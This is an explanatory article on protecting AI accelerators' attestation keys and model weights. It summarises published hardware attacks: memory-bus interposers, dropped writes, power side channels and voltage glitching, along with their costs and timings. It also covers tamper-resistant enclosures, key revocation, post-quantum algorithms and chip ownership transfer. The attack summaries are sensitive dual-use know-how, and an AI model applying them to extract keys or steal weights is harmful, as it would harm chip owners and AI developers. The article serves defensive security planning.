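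AMD's Zen 5 processors can stop the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. This doesn't protect against someone reading the memory bus, which is how Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptographic program, inside a confidential virtual machine. They did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. AMD's security processor has its own memory on the chip, while Intel's attestation keys pass through the server's main memory.

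This is a good argument for keeping attestation keys in dedicated storage, but such storage protects only those keys. In another test, the researchers didn't need an attestation key. They took a private key directly from a program on Secret, a blockchain network, and used it to get a master key that all the network's validating computers shared. The key to a model's weights would be exposed in much the same way if the virtual machine kept it in ordinary memory.

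### Making the processor read old data

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest attack, in which an interposer built from $159 of parts drops selected writes to memory without needing to read the encrypted data. The old contents stay in place and still decrypt correctly, so the processor treats them as the latest version. Memory encryption on these servers keeps data secret but doesn't ensure freshness, meaning that the data is current.

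On Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the researchers used this to replace the measurement of a virtual machine they controlled. Intel's security firmware then signed a report that identified the machine as an approved one. As in Fabricked, the result was a false report with a genuine signature. Intel's stronger memory-integrity mode did not prevent this. In the default mode, the researchers could also switch someone else's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory.

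DDRop requires control of the host's software and one brief visit to install the device, after which the attacker can work remotely. The TEE.fail equipment had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice, but DDRop works with the memory at full speed. WireTap suggests faster memory as one defence, but it would do little against DDRop.

A chip maker therefore has to fix two separate problems. Encryption that changes with every write would stop an observer from recognising repeated values. But the processor would still accept an old encrypted value unless it also kept a trustworthy record of which version was the latest.

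### Measuring power and emissions

A chip's power consumption and radio emissions depend slightly on the data it processes. A single measurement is mostly noise, but averaging N measurements of the same calculation reduces the noise by a factor of √N. If the effect of a key bit is a hundredth as strong as the noise, averaging 10,000 measurements reduces the noise to the strength of the effect. A defence that makes the effect ten times weaker forces the attacker to take a hundred times as many measurements.

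Masking is a common defence. The chip picks a new random number r for each calculation and splits the key k into two parts, r and k ⊕ r. Each part alone is random, so measuring the circuit that handles one part reveals nothing about k. The attacker has to combine measurements of both parts, which usually takes many more measurements. Masking makes the circuit larger and slower, and it can fail if the two parts accidentally influence the same wire.

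Designers can also limit how often a chip uses a key. Caliptra uses its unique device secret only when the chip starts from power-off. If each start took four seconds, an attacker would need 4.6 days to collect 100,000 measurements. An attestation key is easier to measure because the chip signs whenever the host requests a report, so limiting the number of reports per minute would be worthwhile.

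The SL5 draft requires radio shielding and power conditioning under TEMPEST, the US government's programme against eavesdropping on emissions. It also requires shielded racks for the systems that process the most sensitive models. These measures help protect against someone eavesdropping from outside the room, but not against a technician who can attach a probe to the board.

### Disturbing the voltage

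A processor works reliably only within a certain voltage range. A very short drop at the right moment can make it skip an instruction or get a wrong result. If this happens during a signature check, the chip may accept firmware it should have rejected. Disturbing the clock or applying a strong electromagnetic pulse can have similar effects.

In 2021, Buhren and colleagues used voltage drops to attack the security processor in three generations of AMD server chips, Zen 1 to Zen 3. The resulting fault made the boot ROM accept the researchers' public key in place of AMD's. The equipment cost about $42. Once they had found suitable settings for each processor, the average time to a successful attack ranged from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. They could not give a worst-case time because the successes were unevenly spread over time.

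They then ran their own code and extracted the secrets behind AMD's attestation keys, including the Milan (Zen 3) root seed that Shen and Qin later obtained with software alone. An attacker could do this to one processor in a private laboratory and use its key to deceive customers of a cloud company elsewhere. The attack used no firmware bug, so AMD had nothing to patch. The study is five years old and did not cover Zen 4 or Zen 5.

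A chip can monitor its own supply voltage and shut down if it detects a sudden change, as smartcards often do. Buhren and colleagues thought a design patented by NVIDIA was promising. Its circuits run on separate power supplies and monitor each other, so a disturbance on one supply should trigger an alarm on another. An attacker might disturb two supplies at once. AMD's forthcoming Versal TR chips have an additional detector for this case, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*.

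Buhren and colleagues warned that some voltage drops might still cause errors without triggering a given detector. They also argued that authenticating the commands to the voltage regulator would fail because an attacker could replace the regulator, and that moving the regulator into the chip would still leave it open to electromagnetic pulses.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose a fault defeats a boot ROM's signature check once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt takes four seconds. With a success probability p per attempt, the average number of attempts is 1/p:

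1,000 × 4 s = 4,000 s, or about 67 minutes

Now suppose the ROM performs two checks, and the attacker has to defeat both during the same start. If the checks are independent, the probability is p², or one in a million:

1,000,000 × 4 s = 4,000,000 s, or about 46 days

The luckiest one in twenty attackers would defeat the single check within 3.4 minutes and the double check within 2.4 days. An attacker who needs only one key, from any chip, could work on 46 servers at once and expect to succeed in about a day.

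In practice, repeated checks are seldom independent. If the ROM runs the same code twice, the settings that defeat the first check will probably work on the second, and a longer disturbance might disrupt both. Both checks may also read the same copy of a value in memory, so a fault that corrupts that copy before the first check gives both the same wrong result. A fault may also make the processor skip the instruction that starts the checking routine, so neither check runs.

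Let q be the probability that a fault that defeats the first check also defeats the second. The average time is then 4 s / (p × q):

| Probability of defeating the second check too | Average time |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | 46 days |
| 1 in 10 | 11 hours |
| 1 in 2 | 2.2 hours |

A designer can lower q by writing the second check differently from the first, rereading its inputs from their source, and adding a random delay between the two checks. Buhren and colleagues list other precautions, such as using a counter to confirm that the program has gone through every step. They also recommend representing "valid" and "invalid" by values that differ in many bits, so that one flipped bit can't turn a rejection into an approval.

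DICE also limits what an attacker gains from a successful fault, unless a second fault makes the ROM record the wrong hash or leaves the fused secret unlocked.

### Opening the package

Someone who has opened a chip's package can examine the fuses or try to read a key from internal wires while the chip is using it. In *Part II*, the technical volume of a report on hardware safeguards for AI, Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out that reading the wires is also a risk for physically unclonable functions (PUFs), because the key appears in registers and wires each time the chip regenerates it. Reaching those wires probably requires advanced tools, such as a focused ion beam, which can cut and deposit material at a microscopic scale.

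Many of these attacks go through the back of the silicon, where less wiring is in the way. On AMD's Versal TR, a second piece of silicon covers the entire back of the main one and contains sensors. The chip won't start if someone removes or tampers with the cover. AMD expects the first samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028.

These are embedded chips rather than data-centre accelerators. The fastest performs 369 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a fifth of an H100's rate. The cooler on a large accelerator also sits against the back of the chip, so a protective layer there would have to conduct a lot of heat.

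### What the vendors exclude and SL5 requires

Intel and AMD treat attacks on the memory bus as outside their products' threat models. AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel's notice about the work of Chuang and colleagues lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and doesn't change Intel's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA doesn't claim its confidential computing can withstand sophisticated physical tampering either.

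The vendors state their position openly, and it makes sense for a server in a well-guarded building, but it is hard to reconcile with how they present the technology. Buhren and colleagues quote an early AMD description of SEV that promised protection even from a malicious administrator at a cloud data centre. Some administrators can enter the server room, and the promise doesn't cover attacks they could carry out there with an interposer.

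Some customers have also used the technology on hardware that nobody guards. Many blockchain networks accept any computer with a valid attestation report, wherever it is. TEE.fail removed these networks' main reason to trust a stranger's machine.

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues take the opposite position from the vendors. They require tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds confidential data in plaintext, not only around its root of trust. This includes the compute cores, which can't work on encrypted weights, and any accelerator memory that holds unencrypted data. They also ask chip makers to protect against tampering during design and manufacture, since a hidden change to the circuit could bypass all other protections. They leave the choice of mechanism to each organisation.

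An accelerator could reduce the area that needs this protection by encrypting its own memory. Petrie and Aarne give a rough estimate of the cost. An H100 moves about 3 trillion bytes per second to and from its high-bandwidth memory, and encrypting and authenticating each byte takes about 75 operations:

3 × 10^12 × 75 ≈ 2.3 × 10^14 operations per second

This is about 11% of the chip's capacity for 8-bit operations. Encrypting only the links between GPUs would take about 3%. Dedicated circuits could probably encrypt the data more efficiently, but the compute cores would still need physical protection.

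### Seals, sensors and key erasure

Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a system that would let an AI developer prove how it uses its accelerators without revealing its models. Because the accelerator's owner might want to cheat, the accelerator would share a secure enclosure with a processor that checks its work. Enclosures of this kind could also protect a chip's keys.

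A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it. It is the simplest type to build because it probably needs no battery, and the technology could be adapted from the seals and cameras that already monitor nuclear materials. Breaking into one accelerator might go unnoticed, but breaking into a large share of the accelerators in a data centre would be difficult to hide. Tamper-evident enclosures suit a treaty inspector better than a company protecting its weights, because a thief who has copied the weights may not care if somebody finds a broken seal a month later.

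A tamper-responsive enclosure erases its keys as soon as it detects an attack. A fine pattern of conductors runs through its walls, and drilling or cutting changes their electrical properties. Other sensors can detect light, radiation, unusual temperatures or voltage changes. The sensors need a battery so that they keep working if an attacker unplugs the machine.

Key erasure works best for keys in memory that loses its contents without power. A secret in fuses takes longer to destroy, because the chip has to burn every remaining bit. A designer could instead encrypt the fused secret with a key in battery-backed memory, since the chip can erase that key almost immediately. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that the operator investigates any accelerator that stops sending it and doesn't return a compromised one to service.

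Erasing keys doesn't stop the attacker from using the accelerator for something else. If the enclosure is meant to enforce a limit on future use, it has to disable the chip permanently, for example with a damaging voltage surge.

False alarms do more damage when the response to tampering is stronger. If each of 10,000 enclosures raised one false alarm every 50 years, the operator would lose the keys or the chips in about 200 enclosures a year.

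A PUF can be built into the enclosure. The chip then derives a key from the electrical properties of the walls, and anyone who damages them destroys the key. This design needs no battery. But deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds, so Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two.

Accelerators are harder to enclose than the small security modules that have used these methods for decades, because so much heat has to leave through the protected boundary. NVIDIA's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool. A liquid-cooled enclosure could keep its own coolant in a closed loop and pass the heat to an outside loop at the enclosure wall.

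Repairs are also a problem. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of failing in a year, a sealed tray of eight would have a 34% chance of at least one failure, and a sealed rack of 72 would have a 98% chance. The operator would have to include spare accelerators or open the enclosure regularly, and each opening gives an attacker an opportunity. Smaller enclosures avoid this but must fit each accelerator design more closely.

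The best existing devices show that strong protection is possible at a smaller scale. When Petrie and Aarne wrote their report in April 2025, four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they could not estimate the cost per device. Manufacturers publish little about how these enclosures work, so outsiders have little basis for a better estimate.

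### Guarded buildings

Until accelerators have such protection, the main defence is to keep attackers away from them. The SL5 draft uses US government rules for rooms that hold classified information. Its "Red Zones" have no gaps in their walls, floors or ceilings, and each entrance has two interlocking doors. Nobody may be inside alone, and visiting technicians need a constant escort.

Sensors must cover every entry point. Guards have 5 or 15 minutes to respond to an alarm, depending on how the facility stores its sensitive material. Fifteen minutes seems too long for running servers, because the TEE.fail attack takes about that long and De Meulemeester and colleagues say their device can be installed in minutes.

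Guards also can't stop attacks made before delivery. Someone could fit an interposer or swap a memory module while a server is in transit. The draft therefore requires critical hardware to be inspected before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

A customer renting a remote machine needs evidence of where it is. Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets an organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages. The verifier then checks that this identifier matches the one in the attestation evidence. This check adds about 5 milliseconds. An attacker who steals a key from a processor elsewhere can't pass, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a different identifier.

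Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement works similarly but covers only Intel processors. AMD's loaded key identifies the cloud company that holds it, but AMD intends it mainly for such companies. All three methods identify the processor, not the GPU, so the customer still needs proof that the two belong together.

The certificate is also only as trustworthy as the organisation that signs it. Sakurai leaves it to that organisation to deal with insiders and with tampering before delivery. The Ritual analysis adds that a government can compel a cloud company to cooperate and forbid it to tell the customer. The guards work for the cloud company, so they offer a customer little protection if the company itself orders the attack.

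## Replacing keys after a leak or a change of algorithm

When a company learns that an attacker has a key from one of its accelerators, it can replace the key if the key depends on something changeable, such as a random number or the firmware. It can't replace a secret fixed in the silicon.

| What leaked | What renews it | What else to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A session key | Restart | Replace any secrets sent during the session |
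| A firmware-layer key | Firmware update | Make verifiers reject the old version |
| One chip's root secret | New hardware | Revoke the chip's certificate |
| A secret shared by a product line | A new chip design | Work out what the secret exposes by itself |
| The manufacturer's firmware-signing key | Update signed with a spare key, then a fuse change | Make verifiers reject firmware signed with the old key |

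If a session key leaks, a restart replaces the session keys, but the attacker can still use the old key to decrypt any traffic they recorded. If the key to a model's weights passed through that session, the company should encrypt the weights again under a new key, although this doesn't help if the attacker has already copied the weights.

Restarting the chip produces the same firmware-layer key. Updating the affected layer replaces the key, but on a chip with a version chain the update must also raise the security version number. Verifiers must then refuse the old version. NVIDIA can enforce this by revoking the certificate for a release's reference values. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users with a revoked driver or VBIOS to switch to a version that is not revoked.

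Caliptra allows firmware updates without a restart, so a chip running a good version may have run a flawed one earlier. CHIPS Alliance therefore has the chip keep a cumulative measurement of every version it has run since it last started from power-off. The flawed version could have altered the stored measurements of other components, but it couldn't remove itself from this record. A verifier that finds the flawed version in the record can demand a full restart.

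Someone who steals one chip's root secret can compute that chip's identity key after any restart or update. The manufacturer should revoke the chip's certificate, and the owner should stop giving the chip confidential work. The thief can't use the identity key to decrypt recordings of old sessions, because the session keys came from temporary random numbers.

If a secret shared by many chips leaks, the damage depends on whether that secret alone is enough to impersonate a chip. Caliptra's obfuscation key is not enough by itself, because the thief also needs each chip's seed. If a design's shared secret were enough, every chip of that design would need replacing.

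**The manufacturer's firmware-signing key.** Caliptra's fuses can hold the hash of a list of up to four elliptic-curve keys, each with its own revocation bit. The order of the steps matters:

1. The manufacturer signs new firmware with the next key on the list.
2. The owner installs it and restarts the chip from power-off, because the boot ROM refuses to switch signing keys during a live update.
3. The owner burns the old key's revocation bit.

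If the owner burned the bit before installing the new firmware, the chip would reject the firmware it already had. A hostile host can skip all three steps, but Caliptra measures the signing key's number, so a verifier can reject chips that still use the old key.

If the manufacturer's certificate-signing key leaks, revoking it also invalidates the certificates of genuine chips. An owner who recorded its chips' public keys on delivery can still recognise those chips, because their own private keys haven't leaked.

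### Why a stolen key may leave no trace

A verifier checks a signature with three inputs:

Verify(P, m, s) = valid or invalid

Here P is the public key, m is the report and s is the signature. None of them shows where the signature was made. A thief with the private key can put the verifier's nonce and any measurements into a report and sign it, and the result is as valid as a report from the chip. The real chip isn't involved, so its logs have no record of the forged report. Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, notes that an attestation looks the same whether the machine is in a large data centre or a garage.

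Operators can look for indirect signs:

- One identity answers challenges from two places at almost the same time.
- A chip appears to sign reports while it is switched off or away for repair.
- A report lists firmware that the operator never installed on that chip.
- A restart counter goes backwards. Caliptra counts the restarts of each component, and a thief may not know the current number.

A careful thief can avoid all of these by copying the measurements from a recent report and using the key only for verifiers that don't share records with the chip's owner. Someone who extracts a key from their own machine, as in TEE.fail, can keep that machine switched off so its identity appears in only one place.

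The signs of a copied key can also appear when nobody has copied one. A relay attack, which Rezabek and colleagues treat as the main threat to location checks, makes a genuine chip appear to be in the wrong place. Network changes can have a similar effect. If they made one chip in a thousand look duplicated each day, an operator with 10,000 accelerators would have ten false alarms a day.

If an attacker had the access needed to extract a key, it is safer for the operator to assume that the key leaked than to wait for evidence of misuse.

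### One leak in a fleet of 10,000

Consider a company with 10,000 accelerators, eight to a server. If each chip has its own secret and one leaks, the manufacturer revokes one certificate. The company loses 0.01% of its accelerators, or 0.08% while the whole server is out of service for the replacement.

If all 10,000 chips shared one secret that was enough to impersonate any of them, a verifier couldn't tell after a single leak which chip, if any, had signed a report. The company would have to stop its confidential work or accept reports that anyone with the secret could forge.

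Giving each chip its own secret helps less if the attacker can repeat the extraction on other chips. Milan's root seed is different in each processor, but software alone can extract it. If a similar flaw affected the company's accelerators and an intruder controlled 400 of its servers, the 3,200 accelerators in those servers would be suspect. The company needs to find out how the key leaked before deciding how many certificates to revoke.

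The company also needs to know which secrets the stolen identity received. Revocation only prevents future releases, so the company should check the key broker's log back to the earliest date the leak could have happened.

Companies that sign certificates for their own machines must also choose whether to endorse each chip's attestation key or its permanent identifier. Sakurai notes that attestation keys change with every security update, so a company that endorsed those keys would have to repeat the work each time. With four updates a year, 10,000 machines would need 40,000 new endorsements annually. TEE Anchor avoids this repeated work by endorsing the permanent identifier, but that endorsement remains valid after a key leaks, so the company has to withdraw it separately.

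### Revocation and the 24-hour gap

NVIDIA publishes revocations through an Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the service has covered the H100 and its firmware manifests since July 2023. In August 2024, NVIDIA added its NVSwitch chips, which connect GPUs to each other.

The service answers "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The sample answer in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for 24 hours. A verifier can save answers to avoid asking again, and NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* describes a cache that keeps each answer until it expires or until a time limit chosen by the user, whichever comes first.

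Suppose a verifier saves a "good" answer for a certificate at 9:00 and NVIDIA revokes the certificate at 9:05. With a 24-hour cache, the verifier could accept the stolen key for another 23 hours and 55 minutes. If revocations come at random times, the gap averages 12 hours.

A one-hour cache would reduce the average to 30 minutes. But if all 10,000 accelerators attested at least hourly, the verifier would make 240,000 requests a day for their device certificates instead of 10,000. The verifier would also be more exposed to an outage at NVIDIA.

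Even with the cache turned off, an old response can be replayed if the request has no nonce, and the sample command in NVIDIA's documentation doesn't include one.

NVIDIA's attestation results include a device identifier, so a company that discovers a leak itself can immediately add the affected chip to its own blocklist. Keeping such a blocklist is probably the most useful preparation an operator can make, because it works even before NVIDIA has confirmed the leak.

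NVIDIA's results also include a warning for certificates on hold, a form of revocation that the issuer can reverse. A hold suits a chip under investigation, and a cautious policy would treat the hold as a failure until NVIDIA lifts it.

### What field entropy can repair

If a Caliptra chip's unique device secret (UDS) leaks, its owner has a partial remedy. The owner can change the chip's local identity, LDevID, by adding field entropy that a thief with only the UDS doesn't know.

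CHIPS Alliance requires chip makers to provide a key-replacement function that takes a value from the owner, mixes it with a random number from the chip, and burns the result into the next empty fuse slot. Because of the random number, the owner's staff never know the final value. The next time the chip starts from power-off, it has a new LDevID, which the owner registers in a secure setting.

This makes the owner's own checks reliable again if the UDS leaked before delivery. It can also help after a later leak, as long as the attacker can't read the new value too. No general service revokes LDevID certificates, so the owner has to keep a list of accepted LDevIDs and remove the old one from it.

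Field entropy does not replace the factory secret. The owner still relies on the manufacturer's certificate when registering a new LDevID, and any outside verifier without the owner's list will still accept a false LDevID certified with a stolen UDS. The owner can also change the field entropy only a few times before the fuses run out.

The specification describes the space as two 16-byte slots in one place and four 8-byte slots in another. The difference matters to an owner who fills only one slot, because an 8-byte value has only 2^64 possibilities. A thief who had the UDS and the obfuscation key and could test 10 billion candidates a second would need about 58 years to try them all, but with equipment a thousand times faster would need only three weeks. Two 8-byte slots together give 2^128 possibilities, which nobody could search, so an owner with 8-byte slots should fill at least two.

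Caliptra derives the keys for sealing stored data from the same secret as LDevID, so an owner who changes LDevID by adding field entropy should decrypt that data first and seal it again afterwards.

### Quantum computers and keys that can't change

A sufficiently large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, to compute an elliptic-curve private key from its public key. No publicly known machine is large enough, and estimates of when one will be built vary widely.

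A quantum computer able to break current signature algorithms would be a difficult problem for hardware, because a chip may stay in service for many years and its certificate may have no practical expiry date. An attacker with such a computer could take the public key from the certificate and calculate the private identity key without touching the chip. The attacker could calculate the manufacturer's private firmware-signing key in the same way, because each firmware image includes the matching public key.

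A firmware update can't fully move a chip to quantum-resistant algorithms. If the boot ROM can check only elliptic-curve signatures, it will accept firmware from anyone who can forge them. New firmware could create a quantum-resistant attestation key, but the chip would have to certify that key with its old elliptic-curve identity. The new algorithms therefore have to be designed into the chip before it is made.

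Quantum computers pose much less danger to the root secret. The best known quantum attack on key derivation, Grover's algorithm, reduces a search of 2^512 possibilities to roughly 2^256 steps, which is still too many to carry out. Caliptra can therefore derive its elliptic-curve and quantum-resistant keys from the same UDS, but this means the new algorithms offer no protection if the UDS leaks.

CHIPS Alliance added quantum-resistant algorithms in stages:

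| Algorithm | Use in Caliptra | Version | Public key | Signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECDSA P-384 (elliptic curve) | Firmware and identity | 1.0 | 96 bytes | 96 bytes |
| LMS | Firmware | 1.0 | 48 bytes | 1,620 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | Firmware and identity | 2.0 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| ML-KEM-1024 | Agreeing on shared keys | 2.1 | 1,568 bytes | None |

LMS relies only on hash functions, but each key can make only a limited number of signatures. Caliptra's settings allow 32,768 per key, and the manufacturer can have 32 keys. The signer must also never use the same one-time part of a key twice, or an attacker may be able to forge a signature. These restrictions are manageable for a few firmware releases a year but unsuitable for a chip that signs reports constantly. ML-DSA has neither restriction, which is why Caliptra 2.0 could extend quantum resistance to the chip's identity.

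When a chip requires both an elliptic-curve and a quantum-resistant signature on its firmware, an attacker has to forge both. This also protects against an undiscovered flaw in the newer algorithm. For identity, Caliptra produces certificates with both kinds of signature, and the verifier decides which to require. If the verifier accepts the elliptic-curve chain alone, the quantum-resistant ML-DSA signatures add no protection.

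If two sides agree on their keys with elliptic curves, an attacker can record the encrypted session now and decrypt it years later with a quantum computer. ML-KEM is designed to prevent this. One side sends a public key, and the other uses it to send back a random secret that a quantum computer should not be able to recover. Forging a signature years later would not expose a past session, so a company that wants its weights to stay secret for a decade needs quantum-resistant key exchange sooner than quantum-resistant attestation, although the signature keys are harder to replace.

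Caliptra 2.1 offers ML-KEM as a service to the rest of the chip, but the accelerator's own firmware still has to use it. The other sources that the verifier relies on also need new signature algorithms. In NVIDIA's sample, for example, the revocation service signs its response with an elliptic-curve key, so an attacker who could forge that signature could make a revoked chip appear valid.

### Transferring a chip to a new owner

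If an owner burns the hash of their firmware key into a chip's fuses, the next owner can't remove it. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* says usable hardware ends up in landfill because of such permanent keys.

The Open Compute Project has a specification for replaceable owner keys, written by NVIDIA employees. It uses one key to check the owner's signature on firmware and another, the locking key, to control changes of ownership. The owner can choose between three modes:

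| Mode | What survives a power cycle | Who it suits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volatile | Neither key | Owners who check every chip before giving it work |
| Locked | Both keys | Owners who ship machines to places they don't trust |
| Disabled | Only the locking key | Owners who use the manufacturer's firmware but want to stop anyone else from claiming the chip |

To sell a locked chip, the owner requests a challenge, signs it with the private locking key and returns the signature. The chip then erases the locking key and moves the firmware key to temporary memory. After a power cycle, the chip has no owner, and the buyer can install new keys without contacting the seller.

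The challenge can be a random number, the chip's identifier or a fixed value. A fixed value is convenient for a large fleet, but if all 10,000 chips in a fleet used the same value and locking key, someone who recorded one signature could unlock every chip.

A chip without an owner accepts whoever claims it first, and that could be a thief while the chip is in transit. The buyer should therefore use attestation to check which owner keys are installed. OpenTitan has a stricter option in which the chip accepts a new owner only if the current owner has endorsed them. OpenTitan also creates a new owner identity at each transfer, as its *Device Attestation* explains, while the factory identity continues to show that the chip is genuine.

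The Open Compute Project also lets the manufacturer remove an owner's keys during repair. This recovers chips whose owners have lost the locking key, but it also lets the manufacturer, or a thief with its override key, take control of a chip. A manufacturer may let owners disable the override, but an owner who does so and then loses the locking key could be left with a chip that nobody can unlock.

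Buyers should also check the minimum firmware version. Under the specification, each transfer resets the owner's minimum to the manufacturer's baseline, so the chip may again accept old firmware that the previous owner had blocked.

Caliptra's version stores the owner's keys in ordinary memory and ties them to the chip with a key derived from the chip's secret and a count of burned fuses. An even count means unlocked and an odd count means locked, so locking or unlocking the chip burns one fuse. Replacing the firmware key while the chip stays locked burns two, according to CHIPS Alliance's *MCU Firmware Format*. Restoring an old copy of the ownership record should fail because the count has changed.

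### Disposing of a chip

Before selling a chip, the owner should remove their keys and stored data but leave the UDS intact, because the buyer needs it to prove that the chip is genuine. A second-hand buyer may find no empty slots for field entropy. The chip's identity will still work, but the buyer can't use new entropy to protect against a UDS that leaked under a previous owner.

An owner scrapping the chip can destroy the UDS too. Caliptra's boot ROM has a command that erases the UDS seed, the field entropy or both, then reads the fuses back to confirm the result. Data sealed with keys derived from those secrets becomes permanently unreadable. CHIPS Alliance requires authorisation for this kind of erasure in chips seeking US government certification, because an attacker could otherwise use it to disable a working fleet.

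Erasing the fuses does not affect earlier copies of the secret. The manufacturer's certificate for the chip also remains valid, so a thief with a copy could keep impersonating the chip even after it no longer exists. The owner should therefore remove the chip from every list of accepted devices and ask the manufacturer to revoke the certificate.
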